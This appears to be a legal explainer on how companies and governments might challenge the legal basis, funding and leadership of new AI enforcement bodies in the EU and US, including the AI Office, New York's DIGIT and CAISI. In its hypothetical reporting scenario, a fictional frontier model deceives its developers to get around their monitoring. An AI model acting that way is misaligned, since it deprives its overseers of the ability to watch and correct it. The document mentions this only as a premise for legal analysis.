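# Legal Challenges to the Structure of New AI Enforcement Bodies in the United States and the European Union

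## The new AI enforcement bodies and what a structural challenge is

A structural challenge is a legal attack on a public body's right to act. The challenger disputes the law that created the body, or its funding, leadership, independence or powers. The challenger does not have to show that the rule being enforced is unsound or that nobody broke it. Companies and governments have fought such cases for decades over financial, competition and data protection regulators. The issue now arises for artificial intelligence because, since 2024, the European Union and several US states have made new or newly empowered bodies responsible for enforcing AI law.

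An enforcement body is any public body that can investigate, issue orders or impose penalties under an AI law. It can be a new agency, an office inside a ministry or an existing regulator with an added task. Legislators have mostly avoided creating new agencies, so most of the bodies in the table are parts of older institutions. Two of the bodies listed barely meet the definition.

### The bodies and their powers

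| Body | Creator and home | What it can require | Who imposes penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission, 2024; part of the Commission | Information and corrective action on general-purpose AI models and some AI systems | The Commission |
| National market surveillance authorities | Each member state names at least one | Documents, data sets, source code, corrective measures for AI systems | The authority, or a national court where domestic law so provides |
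| New York's DIGIT | State legislature; Department of Financial Services | Registration, incident reports, risk summaries, payment of its costs | DIGIT for filing failures; a court, when the attorney general sues, for the rest |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Existing state office, with a new task since 2025 | Receives reports; no power to order | A court, when the attorney general sues |
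| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Existing state agency, with a new task since 2026 | Registration, incident reports, fees | The agency for filing failures; a court, when the attorney general sues, for the rest |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Congress, 1914; a separate federal commission | An end to unfair or deceptive practices | Mostly federal courts |
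| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce Department, 2025; inside its standards institute | Nothing; tests models by agreement | Nobody |

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes the EU's enforcement system as a hybrid. National authorities police most AI systems, while the Commission alone polices general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. The Commission does this through the AI Office, which it created by its own act, the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office*, before the AI Act became law. According to Hunton's *European Commission to Establish AI Office*, the office sits inside the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology and works under that department's annual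 management plan. The office therefore has no legal existence of its own, and the Commission issues any fines over general-purpose models.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, expanded the office's remit in 2026. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). According to the European Parliament's summary, the office now has exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or companies in the same undertaking, developed both the model and the system. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* also includes systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. It lists exceptions to the office's exclusive competence, including systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital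 Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the new powers from 2 August 2026.

Each member state must name two kinds of national competent authority. A notifying authority designates the bodies that assess high-risk systems before they go on sale, as Marcelin explains. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, market surveillance authorities can access documentation, data sets and source code, request corrections and impose penalties. States have given this job to very different bodies. The Commission's list of contact points names Italy's cybersecurity agency, a consumer rights centre in Latvia, Lithuania's communications regulator, a Spanish agency devoted to AI and an Irish government minister. Only eight of the 27 states had an entry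 in March 2026.

In the United States, the states have acted first. California, New York and Illinois have passed closely related laws on "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The laws place heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. In all three states, an office collects reports and the attorney general sues, but the offices differ considerably in strength.

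California's body is the weakest. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports within 15 days of discovery and, normally every three months, summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models. The office cannot issue orders to developers or fine them. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which must be sought in court and can reach $1 million per violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* overstates the office's role by listing it as California's enforcement body.

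New York created an office that is closer to a regulator. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took its final form in March 2026, with the amendment set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It places the office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the Department of Financial Services, under the department's superintendent. DIGIT receives incident reports, which developers must submit within 72 hours. It also registers large developers, charges them a share of its costs and makes rules, which may include new reporting requirements. After notice and a hearing, it can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file its disclosure statement.

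New York's attorney general sues over more serious violations, including late incident reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million the first time a developer breaks the law and $3 million each time after that, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The codified text, the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), only lets the attorney general bring a civil action to recover these penalties, so a court decides, although the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the attorney general as "imposing" them. Much of the law on fines depends on whether the enforcer or a court imposes them. The attorney general can bring these suits only against large developers, although every frontier developer has to report incidents.

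Illinois followed in July 2026 and went further than the other two by requiring an annual independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires incident reports to go to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. The agency can levy the same $1,000 a day for filing failures. Only the attorney general can sue for the larger penalties, which have the same ceilings as New York's. From 2028, large developers must hire a private auditor, who will do some of the checking that a public inspector might otherwise do.

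The FTC is the closest thing to a federal AI enforcer. Its main tool is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC can order a company to stop after its own administrative hearing, but the government has to go to federal court for most civil penalties. The FTC may also oppose the state bodies. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) reports that the FTC issued an AI policy statement within days of that Supreme Court decision, which concerned the President's power to dismiss FTC commissioners. In the statement, the FTC asserted that Section 5 could preempt, or displace, certain state AI laws, but acknowledged that its founding statute has no express preemption clause.

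The Commerce Department formed CAISI in 2025 out of the former US AI Safety Institute to test models under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI cannot issue orders or fines, so companies have little to challenge, and it is not strictly an enforcement body. It would become one if Congress made its tests compulsory and attached penalties to them.

### Attacking the regulator instead of the rule

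A company facing a penalty under an AI law can contest the facts by arguing that the incident never happened or that it filed the report on time. If it wins, the court overturns only that decision. The company can also contest the substance of the rule. In a vagueness claim, for example, it argues that nobody could tell from the text what the law required. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the federal government to make two other arguments of this kind against the RAISE Act, that its disclosure duties compel speech and that a patchwork of state requirements burdens interstate commerce. If a court accepts one of these arguments, it strikes down the rule, regardless of which office was applying it.

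A structural challenge is an objection to how a regulator is set up. A rough test is to imagine the same rule enforced with different officials, different funding, or a court instead of an agency hearing. If the objection would disappear, it is structural; otherwise, it is probably about the rule.

Preemption fits this test badly, because moving a duty from one New York office to another would not cure a conflict with federal law. It still belongs among the structural grounds because a federal statute can bar states from regulating an entire field. A state regulator in that field would then have nothing to enforce, however well the legislature designed it.

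The distinction matters because a defect in the regulator's structure affects every case it brings, so all the companies it pursues can raise the same argument, including those that plainly broke the rule.

### The American and European settings

The US Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, the execution of the laws to the President and the decision of cases to the courts. A regulator that writes rules, prosecutes breaches and sets fines does some of each, and most American structural challenges are based on this combination. The challenger may argue that Congress delegated too much of its lawmaking power, that the President has too little control over the officials who execute the law, or that the agency is doing the work of a judge and jury. The Constitution also prescribes how officials with significant authority are appointed. Most of these limits bind only the federal government.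 A state office such as DIGIT is subject to its own state's constitution and to the parts of the federal Constitution that bind states, such as free speech, due process and the rule that valid federal law overrides state law.

The EU has only the powers that its member states confer on it by treaty, so every EU measure must be based on a treaty article. Institutions such as the Commission get their powers directly from the treaties. The EU legislature sets up EU agencies as separate bodies, and the Meroni doctrine, from a 1958 judgment, limits them to clearly defined, reviewable powers without wide policy discretion. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the doctrine is hard to apply to it. Member states do most everyday enforcement through their own authorities, and EU law can require them to set up these authorities and make them independent. A company challenges a Commission fine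 in the EU's General Court and a national authority's fine in that country's courts, which can refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice.

### A late report and seven ways to attack the regulator

Suppose that in March 2027 a fictional company, Meridale, discovers that one of its frontier models has deceived its developers to get around their monitoring, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Meridale is a large frontier developer that sells its models in the United States and Europe. It reports the incident seven days after discovering it, which is within California's 15-day limit but more than twice the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow. EU law also requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

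Meridale could say that it had no reasonable belief in an incident until the Friday, which is an argument about facts. It could say that "materially increased catastrophic risk" is too vague to obey, which is an argument about substance. If it goes for the regulator instead, it has these grounds to choose from:

1. Legal basis and funding. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rests on Article 114 of the EU's main working treaty, which allows laws that harmonise the internal market. Meridale could argue that the article does not cover this much central enforcement. In New York it could attack the charges on developers that pay for DIGIT.
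2. Control over officials. Against a federal body, Meridale could argue that the official who brought the case took office improperly, or that for-cause removal protection, a rule allowing dismissal only for stated reasons, shields that official from the President.
3. Independence. National authorities in the EU must do their work independently and without bias. Meridale could object to one that is, or takes instructions from, a government minister.
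4. Designation. It could argue that a member state never validly named the authority, or named it without passing the national law that gives it powers.
5. Power to fine. It could object that the same body investigated, found the violation and set the penalty. The Commission does all this. New York's attorney general does not, since a late report there goes to a court; the objection would bite on DIGIT's daily penalties for missing filings.
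6. Delegation. DIGIT may add reporting requirements of its own, and Illinois will rely on private auditors. Meridale could argue that a legislature has given away power it had to keep.
7. Preemption. It could argue that federal law has displaced the state's regulator.

No single court could hear every challenge on the list, because European courts decide disputes over designation under the AI Act and American courts decide those over the federal displacement of state law. Meridale might even argue in Washington that one official has too much protection from dismissal and in a European capital that another has too little.

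### Who brings these cases

Regulated firms want the penalty cancelled or at least delayed. They usually care less about whether the regulator survives, and some would settle for a court order that slows it down during a product launch. A dismissed official wants reinstatement or lost pay. The official has to defend the protection from dismissal that a firm would attack, so the two can face the same regulator in court with opposite legal arguments.

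Governments sue over which of them should be in charge. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 announced an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws at odds with federal policy. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) quotes the reason a White House official gave in September 2026: "The most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". If such a suit succeeded, either the federal government alone would regulate the area or no one would. In the EU, a member state can ask the Court of Justice to annul a law that moves supervision to Brussels, as the Omnibus does for some AI systems. That state would be defending its own authority's remit and might not object to the rules themselves.

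The European Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a member state that fails to name a market surveillance authority. Its aim is to get a working regulator in place, which is the opposite of what most challengers want. A company under investigation in that state may be content for the authority to remain unnamed.

### No ruling yet on an AI-specific body

As of early December 2026, no US or EU court has ruled on the structure of a body set up specifically to enforce AI law, partly because the bodies are so new. The AI Office has had its enlarged powers since August, and DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, New York's attorney general announced a unit to bring RAISE Act cases and was still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027,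 and Illinois requires large developers to register from the same day. A firm also usually needs an order, a demand or a penalty before it has something to contest. The decided cases therefore come almost entirely from other fields, and applying them to DIGIT or the AI Office requires inference, which is stronger on some grounds than on others.

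## Legal basis and funding: whether the body was lawfully created and paid for

A public body's legal basis is the law that creates it and gives it its powers. Challengers tend to conflate three questions about it. The first is whether a legislature, or anyone else with the authority, created the body. The second is whether a law lets the body do what it did to a particular company. The third is whether the body acted through the type of legal measure that the law prescribes, such as a published regulation instead of an annex to a decision. Courts have treated these questions very differently. In the cases below, an American regulator lost because it lacked the power to act, and European regulators lost mainly because they used the wrong type of measure, but none lost because it was unlawfully created. The legislature must also authorise a regulator's spending, not just its work.

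### A testing centre without a statute

CAISI has a thinner legal basis than the other American bodies because no act of Congress created it. The Biden administration started its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting "under the direction of President Trump" (NIST, 2025), announced that the institute would become CAISI and stay within NIST. FedScoop reports that it still lacks formal authorization.

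The centre has since changed its name again, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* records. "Super intelligence" is the President's preferred term for AI. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department did not change legal language when it adopted the term in October 2026. No statute established the centre, so its name was not fixed in law when the Commerce Department changed it.

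An executive decision is enough to create an office like CAISI, because a department can organise its own staff and Congress had already given NIST the job of developing voluntary AI standards. But CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary, so a developer that refuses to hand over a model breaks no law. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observes that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI's staff.

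The same article reports that when the administration wanted to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, in 2026, the Commerce Department did so with export controls, which rest on a statute. The centre appears to have tested one of the models days earlier, but its findings seem to have had little influence.

If the President ordered the centre to make its tests compulsory, the government would struggle to name a statute that allowed this. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The government might reply that Congress has been funding the centre. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) puts the appropriation for fiscal 2026 at up to $10 million, and Transformer also reports a $10 million loan from a federal technology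 fund, spread over two years. Congress can ratify an executive act by funding it, but in *Ex parte Endo* (1944) the Supreme Court required the appropriation to show plainly that Congress meant to confer the precise authority claimed. Funding for voluntary tests does not show that Congress meant to authorise compulsory ones.

For now, the centre is at greater risk from the administration that runs it than from the courts, and none of the actions described here required a vote in Congress. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would start answering to presidential advisers. By November, two former officials had described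 an informal arrangement of this kind to the Associated Press, whose article ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

In July 2024, 50 groups asked the Senate Commerce Committee for a statute, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). A House committee has since approved a bill by 29 votes to none. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would order the Commerce secretary to establish the centre within NIST and would authorise $20 million a year, and the section would expire after five years. The bill would deny the centre's director "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". It would also bar federal, state and local governments from regulating a developer's related activities using what the developer hands over.

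The bill would therefore settle whether the centre was lawfully created, but would give it no power to compel companies. A company challenging a compulsory demand from the centre would have an easier case after the bill passed than before. The Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Transformer describes, would go further by moving the centre out of NIST and having it license the private organisations that audit AI models.

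### Old statutes and new technology after *Loper Bright*

Nobody can seriously dispute that the FTC was lawfully created, since Congress founded it in 1914. But its statute predates commercial AI, so when the FTC acts against an AI company, the dispute is over how broadly the statute applies.

Until 2024, federal regulators had an advantage in such arguments. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), if a statute was ambiguous, courts accepted the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable, even if the judges would have read it differently.

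In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, which had required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. The case arose when owners of herring boats objected to a federal rule that made them pay for the observers who monitored their catch. The statute let the fisheries agency put observers on board but did not specify who paid for them in the herring fishery. The lower courts had applied *Chevron* to uphold the rule, and the Supreme Court sent the question of who pays back to them.

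Agencies kept some influence over how courts read statutes after *Chevron* was overruled. A court can still find an agency's reading persuasive, especially if it is long-standing and the agency knows the field. Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion, with words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", and the court then checks only that the agency stayed within the limits. Earlier judgments that upheld agency action under *Chevron* remain good law.

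The nearest guide to what this means for AI is a case about broadband. Federal communications law regulates a "telecommunications service" much more heavily than an "information service", and Congress defined both terms before most homes had broadband. The Federal Communications Commission reclassified broadband several times, and courts applying *Chevron* upheld both classifications. In January 2025 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit decided the question itself, holding that broadband is an information service. It struck down the commission's net neutrality rules because the commission had no power to make them.

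The FTC's legal risk depends on what it tries to do. If it acts against a company for lying about what its chatbot can do, it is applying an ordinary ban on deception to a new product, and *Loper Bright* changes little. A rule requiring developers to test models before release would be far more vulnerable to legal challenge. The FTC would probably have to call the failure to test "unfair", which Congress has defined as causing substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide how much of AI safety that definition covers. If the rule were of great economic or political importance, the judge might also require clear authorisation from Congress, as the Supreme Court did in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022).

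The loss of deference also limits an FTC that wants less regulation. In 2026, the agency asserted that Section 5 can displace some state AI laws, but courts owe no deference to that reading of the statute.

*Loper Bright* does not bind state courts, because it rests on the federal Administrative Procedure Act. A New York court reviewing DIGIT would apply New York law, under which judges already decide pure questions of statutory meaning themselves and defer to agencies mainly where the answer depends on specialist knowledge. DIGIT also needs a less expansive reading of its statute, which dates from this decade and expressly refers to frontier models, incident reports and registration.

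### The AI Office and the powers of the Commission

Like CAISI, the AI Office began with an executive decision, but the two differ in almost every other way. In its January 2024 decision, the Commission was only organizing its own staff, which the treaties allow, and the office had no power over any company.

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, then gave the Commission itself the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate models and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires the Commission to entrust supervision to the AI Office, and defines any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission.

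This drafting leaves little to challenge. If a court annulled the 2024 decision, the Commission would still hold every power and could give the work to another department the next day. A more promising objection would be that the wrong person took a particular decision. The Commission acts as a college, meaning its members adopt important decisions together. In *Commission v BASF* (1994), the Court of Justice annulled a cartel decision because the Commission had not properly adopted and authenticated the text it sent to the companies. An AI company could make the same complaint about a fine if officials changed the text after the commissioners had voted. But that mistake would affect only one case, and the Commission could correct it.

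To do lasting damage, a company would have to challenge the AI Act's basis in the treaties. The EU legislature relied mainly on Article 114, the power to harmonise the internal market, and added an article on data protection for some of the rules. That power has limits. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising, because much of the ban did nothing to help goods or services move between countries. A company could similarly argue that EU supervision of a model does not harmonise anything.

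Later cases make that argument hard to win. In 2006 the Court of Justice accepted Article 114's predecessor as the basis for an EU cybersecurity agency because the agency's tasks were closely linked to harmonised rules. It went further in 2014, when the United Kingdom challenged the European Securities and Markets Authority's emergency power to ban short selling, or betting on a falling price. The Court held that Article 114 can support decisions aimed at particular firms, rejecting the United Kingdom's argument that such decisions were not harmonisation.

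Both of those cases concerned separate agencies. The Commission's legal position is stronger because the treaties themselves create it. The AI Act also sets conditions for selling products across the single market, a typical use of Article 114. The weakest point may be the 2026 Omnibus, which transferred responsibility for some AI systems away from national authorities. A challenger could question how the transfer helps the single market when the rules are the same either way. The legislature could answer that 27 authorities may apply the same rules differently, and a court would probably accept that argument under existing case law.

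### The platform fee judgments

The Commission's most instructive recent defeat concerned the fee it charges large platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online content. The Commission lost because it used the wrong kind of legal act, and its right to regulate was not at issue.

The DSA makes very large online platforms and search engines pay an annual fee for their own supervision. The Commission must set out the detailed method for calculating the fees in a delegated act. It consults experts from every member state before adopting the act, and the European Parliament and the Council can block the act before it takes effect. The Commission then applies the method to each company in an implementing act, which gets much lighter scrutiny.

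The Commission adopted the delegated act in March 2023, designated Facebook, Instagram and TikTok as very large platforms in April, and set each platform's 2023 fee in November. In *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate*, Foo gives the fee as 0.05% of worldwide net income, the ceiling in the DSA. The DSA also required each fee to be proportionate to the platform's average monthly users in the EU.

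Counting those users was the problem. The delegated act listed three sources of figures (the company's own reports, its answers to requests, and "any other information available") but gave no method for counting. The Commission doubted that the platforms' own figures were comparable, and it did not have all of them. So it devised a common counting method using data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, and annexed the method to its decision for each company.

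Meta and TikTok sued separately, and both won on 10 September 2025. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the EU General Court ruled that the Commission should have set out its method for counting users in a delegated act, not an annex. The number of users was an "essential and indispensable element" of the fee, and the DSA required a delegated act to set out the detailed methodology. The court held that a list of three sources did not meet that requirement, and that by using an annex the Commission had avoided the scrutiny a delegated act would have received. The court did not object to a common method or to the use of outside data.

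The Commission argued that the annex merely explained its reasoning, but the court replied that a long, general document meant for every platform was a rule, whatever the Commission called it. The Commission also argued that a method fixed in a delegated act would need updating every year. The court pointed out that, under the DSA, delegated acts are meant to deal with changes in markets and technology. Nor could the Commission show that an annex protected business secrets better than a delegated act would.

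The court annulled the decisions but temporarily kept them in effect, so the companies got no money back. It found an error in how the Commission had calculated the amount, but none in the obligation to pay. According to De la Vega (2025), in *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee*, the Commission can comply by adopting a new delegated act or by adding the counting method to the existing one.

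The Commission appealed the judgment in Meta's case on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*. MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reports appeals in both Meta's and TikTok's cases. The Commission's 12 months to replace the decisions begin only when the judgments become final, so the appeals also give it more time. Meta has meanwhile brought a separate case against its 2025 fee, according to MLex's *Meta goes to EU court again*.

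The AI Act has a similar weakness in how computing power is measured. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. It also allows the Commission to adopt a delegated act on how to calculate figures such as training compute. In July 2025 the Commission explained how to estimate training compute in an annex to guidelines. A developer whose model barely exceeds the threshold under that method could argue, as TikTok did, that the Commission should have set its method in a delegated act.

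No court has considered this argument, and it is weaker than TikTok's. The DSA requires the Commission to set out its method in a delegated act, while the AI Act only allows it to. The threshold is also in the legislation, and the guidelines do not formally bind anyone. The argument would become stronger if the Commission started treating the annex as binding when it classifies models. The Commission could remove most of the risk by adopting the delegated act first.

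### How the regulator is paid

The U.S. Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under "Appropriations made by Law". Congress votes most agencies' budgets every year, but it arranged for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created in 2010, to get its money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The bureau's director requests whatever is reasonably necessary, up to a cap, and the Federal Reserve pays.

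A trade association of payday lenders challenged this arrangement to overturn a 2017 rule on how lenders collect payments from borrowers' bank accounts. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that the funding was unconstitutional and struck down the rule. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). Justice Thomas wrote that an appropriation is a law that authorises spending from a specified source for designated purposes, and that Congress need not vote the money annually or fix the exact amount. He noted that the earliest Congresses had let the customs service and the Post Office fund themselves from the money they collected. Justice Alito, dissenting, thought that the decision let Congress permanently give up its control over an agency.

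The ruling supports standing funding written into a statute, and its historical examples help the case for agencies funded by fees. If Congress created a federal AI regulator, it could probably make developers pay for it without an annual vote, as long as the law named the source and purpose of the money.

Opponents of the bureau then turned to the wording of its statute, which lets it draw on the "combined earnings" of the Federal Reserve System. From September 2022 the Federal Reserve was paying out more in interest than it took in. Lenders argued that "earnings" meant profits, so the bureau had no lawful source of money. In November 2025 the Justice Department adopted the same reading. The bureau's leadership, which had been trying to shrink it, told a court that the money would run out early in 2026.

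The bureau's staff union, which was already in court to stop the cuts, defended the funding against the bureau's own managers. On 30 December 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson in Washington rejected the government's reading and held that "earnings" covers all the money the Federal Reserve takes in. In January 2026 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, asked for $145 million. By then Congress had nearly halved the cap. Judge Jackson's ruling protects standing funding from a hostile reading, but a funding law that named a fixed sum, or gross income, would have prevented the dispute. The episode also showed that funding is at risk when it depends on a request from a director who may not want it.

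European court cases about funding have mostly concerned levies on banks. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that winds up large failing banks, manages a rescue fund that banks pay into every year. Hypo Vorarlberg, an Austrian bank, has challenged its contributions for years. In 2019 it had its 2016 contribution annulled because the Board had not properly authenticated its decision.

In May 2024 the bank won again, over its contribution for 2022. Agence Europe's *EU General Court annuls Hypo Vorarlberg Bank's ex ante contributions* reports that the Board had applied a regulation made by the Council of the EU. The Commission normally adopts such implementing measures, and the legislature must give reasons for choosing the Council instead. It gave none when it passed the underlying law in 2014, so both the provision empowering the Council and the Council's regulation were unlawful. The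 Council had also changed the basis of the calculation without the power to do so. The Board had collected more in total than the annual limit of 12.5% of the fund's expected final size. The court again kept the annulled decision in effect while the authorities corrected the defects.

The Board could have avoided only the last of these mistakes. The others were in legislation that it had no power to amend. Such mistakes are a problem for any regulator funded by a levy, because each annual bill gives companies a new chance to search the whole chain of legislation for errors. The ruling favours levies whose formula and ceiling are set in properly reasoned legislation. Like the platform fee judgments, it also gives an advantage to a regulator that is funded from the ordinary budget and sends no bills.

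The AI Office is funded from the EU budget through the Commission, and the AI Act as passed in 2024 charges developers no annual supervisory fee. Developers therefore have no such fee to challenge in court, and the office's funding depends on budget negotiations rather than litigation.

DIGIT is more open to a funding challenge because it charges large developers a share of its costs. The Supreme Court's ruling on the consumer bureau does not settle whether this arrangement is lawful, since the federal appropriations clause concerns the federal Treasury. New York's constitution allows the state to pay out money only under an appropriation passed within the previous two years. DIGIT therefore needs both the developers' payments and the legislature's regular approval to spend money.

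The most likely dispute is over how DIGIT divides its costs among developers. A developer could argue that the office used a formula the statute does not support, or charged for work unrelated to frontier models. These arguments would concern the office's legal powers and the form of its decision, much like those that succeeded in Luxembourg, though a New York court would decide them under state law. Because DIGIT bills only large developers, it has few companies to charge, and its budget could fall seriously short if one of them withheld its share during a lawsuit.

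## Presidential control over federal regulators: removal and appointment

A federal regulator can face a legal challenge over how its leaders are appointed or removed, even if its statute is sound and its funding is secure. Article II of the US Constitution, which sets out the President's powers, limits how Congress can arrange for officials to be appointed and removed. Since June 2026, the President has been able to dismiss the leaders of most federal regulators for any reason. The rules on appointment are more detailed, and a new AI office could break one by accident. Neither set of rules applies to state offices.

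### Why Congress protected commissioners

For-cause removal protection stops a President from dismissing an official merely for disagreeing about policy. Congress used it in 1887 for the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. The President could remove the five commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress used the same words for the FTC in 1914.

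Congress combined the removal protection with other rules for the FTC. No more than three of its five commissioners can belong to the same party, and they serve staggered seven-year terms. Congress wanted specialists who would treat a President's friends and enemies alike and keep policy steady when the White House changed hands. The other rules depend on the removal protection. A President who can dismiss commissioners at will can get around the party limit by dismissing everyone from the other party, and can end a seven-year term at any time.

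In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving the cause that the law required. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay. Precedent seemed to favour Roosevelt, since in *Myers v. United States* (1926) the Supreme Court had let a President dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. But in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It reasoned that a postmaster was a purely executive official, while the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power". On this view the commission assisted the other two branches by investigating and reporting for Congress and by recommending remedies to the courts in antitrust cases.

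The view that the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) powers were not executive was doubtful even in 1935, when the FTC could already order companies to stop competing unfairly, and later justices rejected it. In 1988 the Court acknowledged that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. In 2010 it struck down a double layer of protection against removal at an accounting regulator. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could dismiss the regulator's members, and only for cause, while the SEC's own commissioners were also protected. In 2020 the Court struck down the removal protection of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director. Each time it left *Humphrey's Executor* standing for commissions with several members.

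In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no neglect or malfeasance, only that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement because *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the same agency and statutory words. The Supreme Court suspended that order and took the case before the appeals court had ruled. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the Court held that the FTC's removal protection was unconstitutional and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

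### What counts as executive power

Chief Justice Roberts based the majority opinion on three premises: the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, regulating private parties is an exercise of that power, and the President controls that power only if he can dismiss at will the people who use it. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, responded to each premise.

Roberts argued that all executive power belongs to the President. He cited the opening words of Article II, which vest "the executive Power" in one President, and the Constitutional Convention's refusal to create an executive council. He also cited a 1789 debate in the First Congress about setting up the Department of Foreign Affairs. Members deleted a clause that made the secretary "removable by the President" because it might look as if Congress was granting the power to remove him, and substituted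 wording that assumed the President already had it.

Sotomayor replied that one can support having a single President without supporting an unlimited presidential power to dismiss officials. The Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, and it leaves Congress to create the offices. Alexander Hamilton, a leading advocate of a single executive, wrote during the ratification debates that the Senate would have to consent to dismissals. Sotomayor argued that Congress was deciding in 1789 whether the Senate had a say in dismissals, not whether a statute could limit the reasons for them.

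Roberts reasoned that if the Constitution gives the President the removal power, Congress cannot limit it. That follows only if the members of Congress in 1789 believed the power was unlimited. Sotomayor cited scholars who had studied the 1789 debate and concluded that Congress had not settled the point, including some who broadly favour the majority's view of the presidency. The history is less clear than the majority suggested, though lower courts must follow the ruling either way.

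The premise about regulation matters most for AI because it determines which bodies the ruling covers. Roberts pointed to three things the FTC does. It writes binding rules, which includes deciding what "unfair or deceptive" means. It investigates companies and decides cases against them in-house. It also sues in federal court for penalties and refunds, as when it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025. More generally, an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out an instruction from Congress "against private parties".

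Sotomayor did not deny that the FTC has executive power, but she argued that it had much the same powers in 1935, so nothing had changed to justify a different result. If newer powers such as seeking civil penalties made the difference, the Court could strike down those powers and leave the commissioners' protection from removal in place. That alternative would have let Congress keep an agency independent by giving it fewer powers, which might have suited an AI regulator valued mainly for its technical judgment. The majority replied that *Humphrey's Executor* had rested on the FTC having no executive power at all, and that the dissent could not keep the result while abandoning the reason for it.

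Roberts argued that an official who can use the President's power against the President's wishes is not a subordinate, and that voters cannot tell whom to blame for what a protected official does. Sotomayor listed the President's other means of control: he names the FTC's chair, influences its budget and could always dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job. The agency's priorities had shifted from one administration to the next even with the removal protection in place. She added that the Constitution also values continuity and impartiality, and that elected politicians should decide how to weigh these against accountability.

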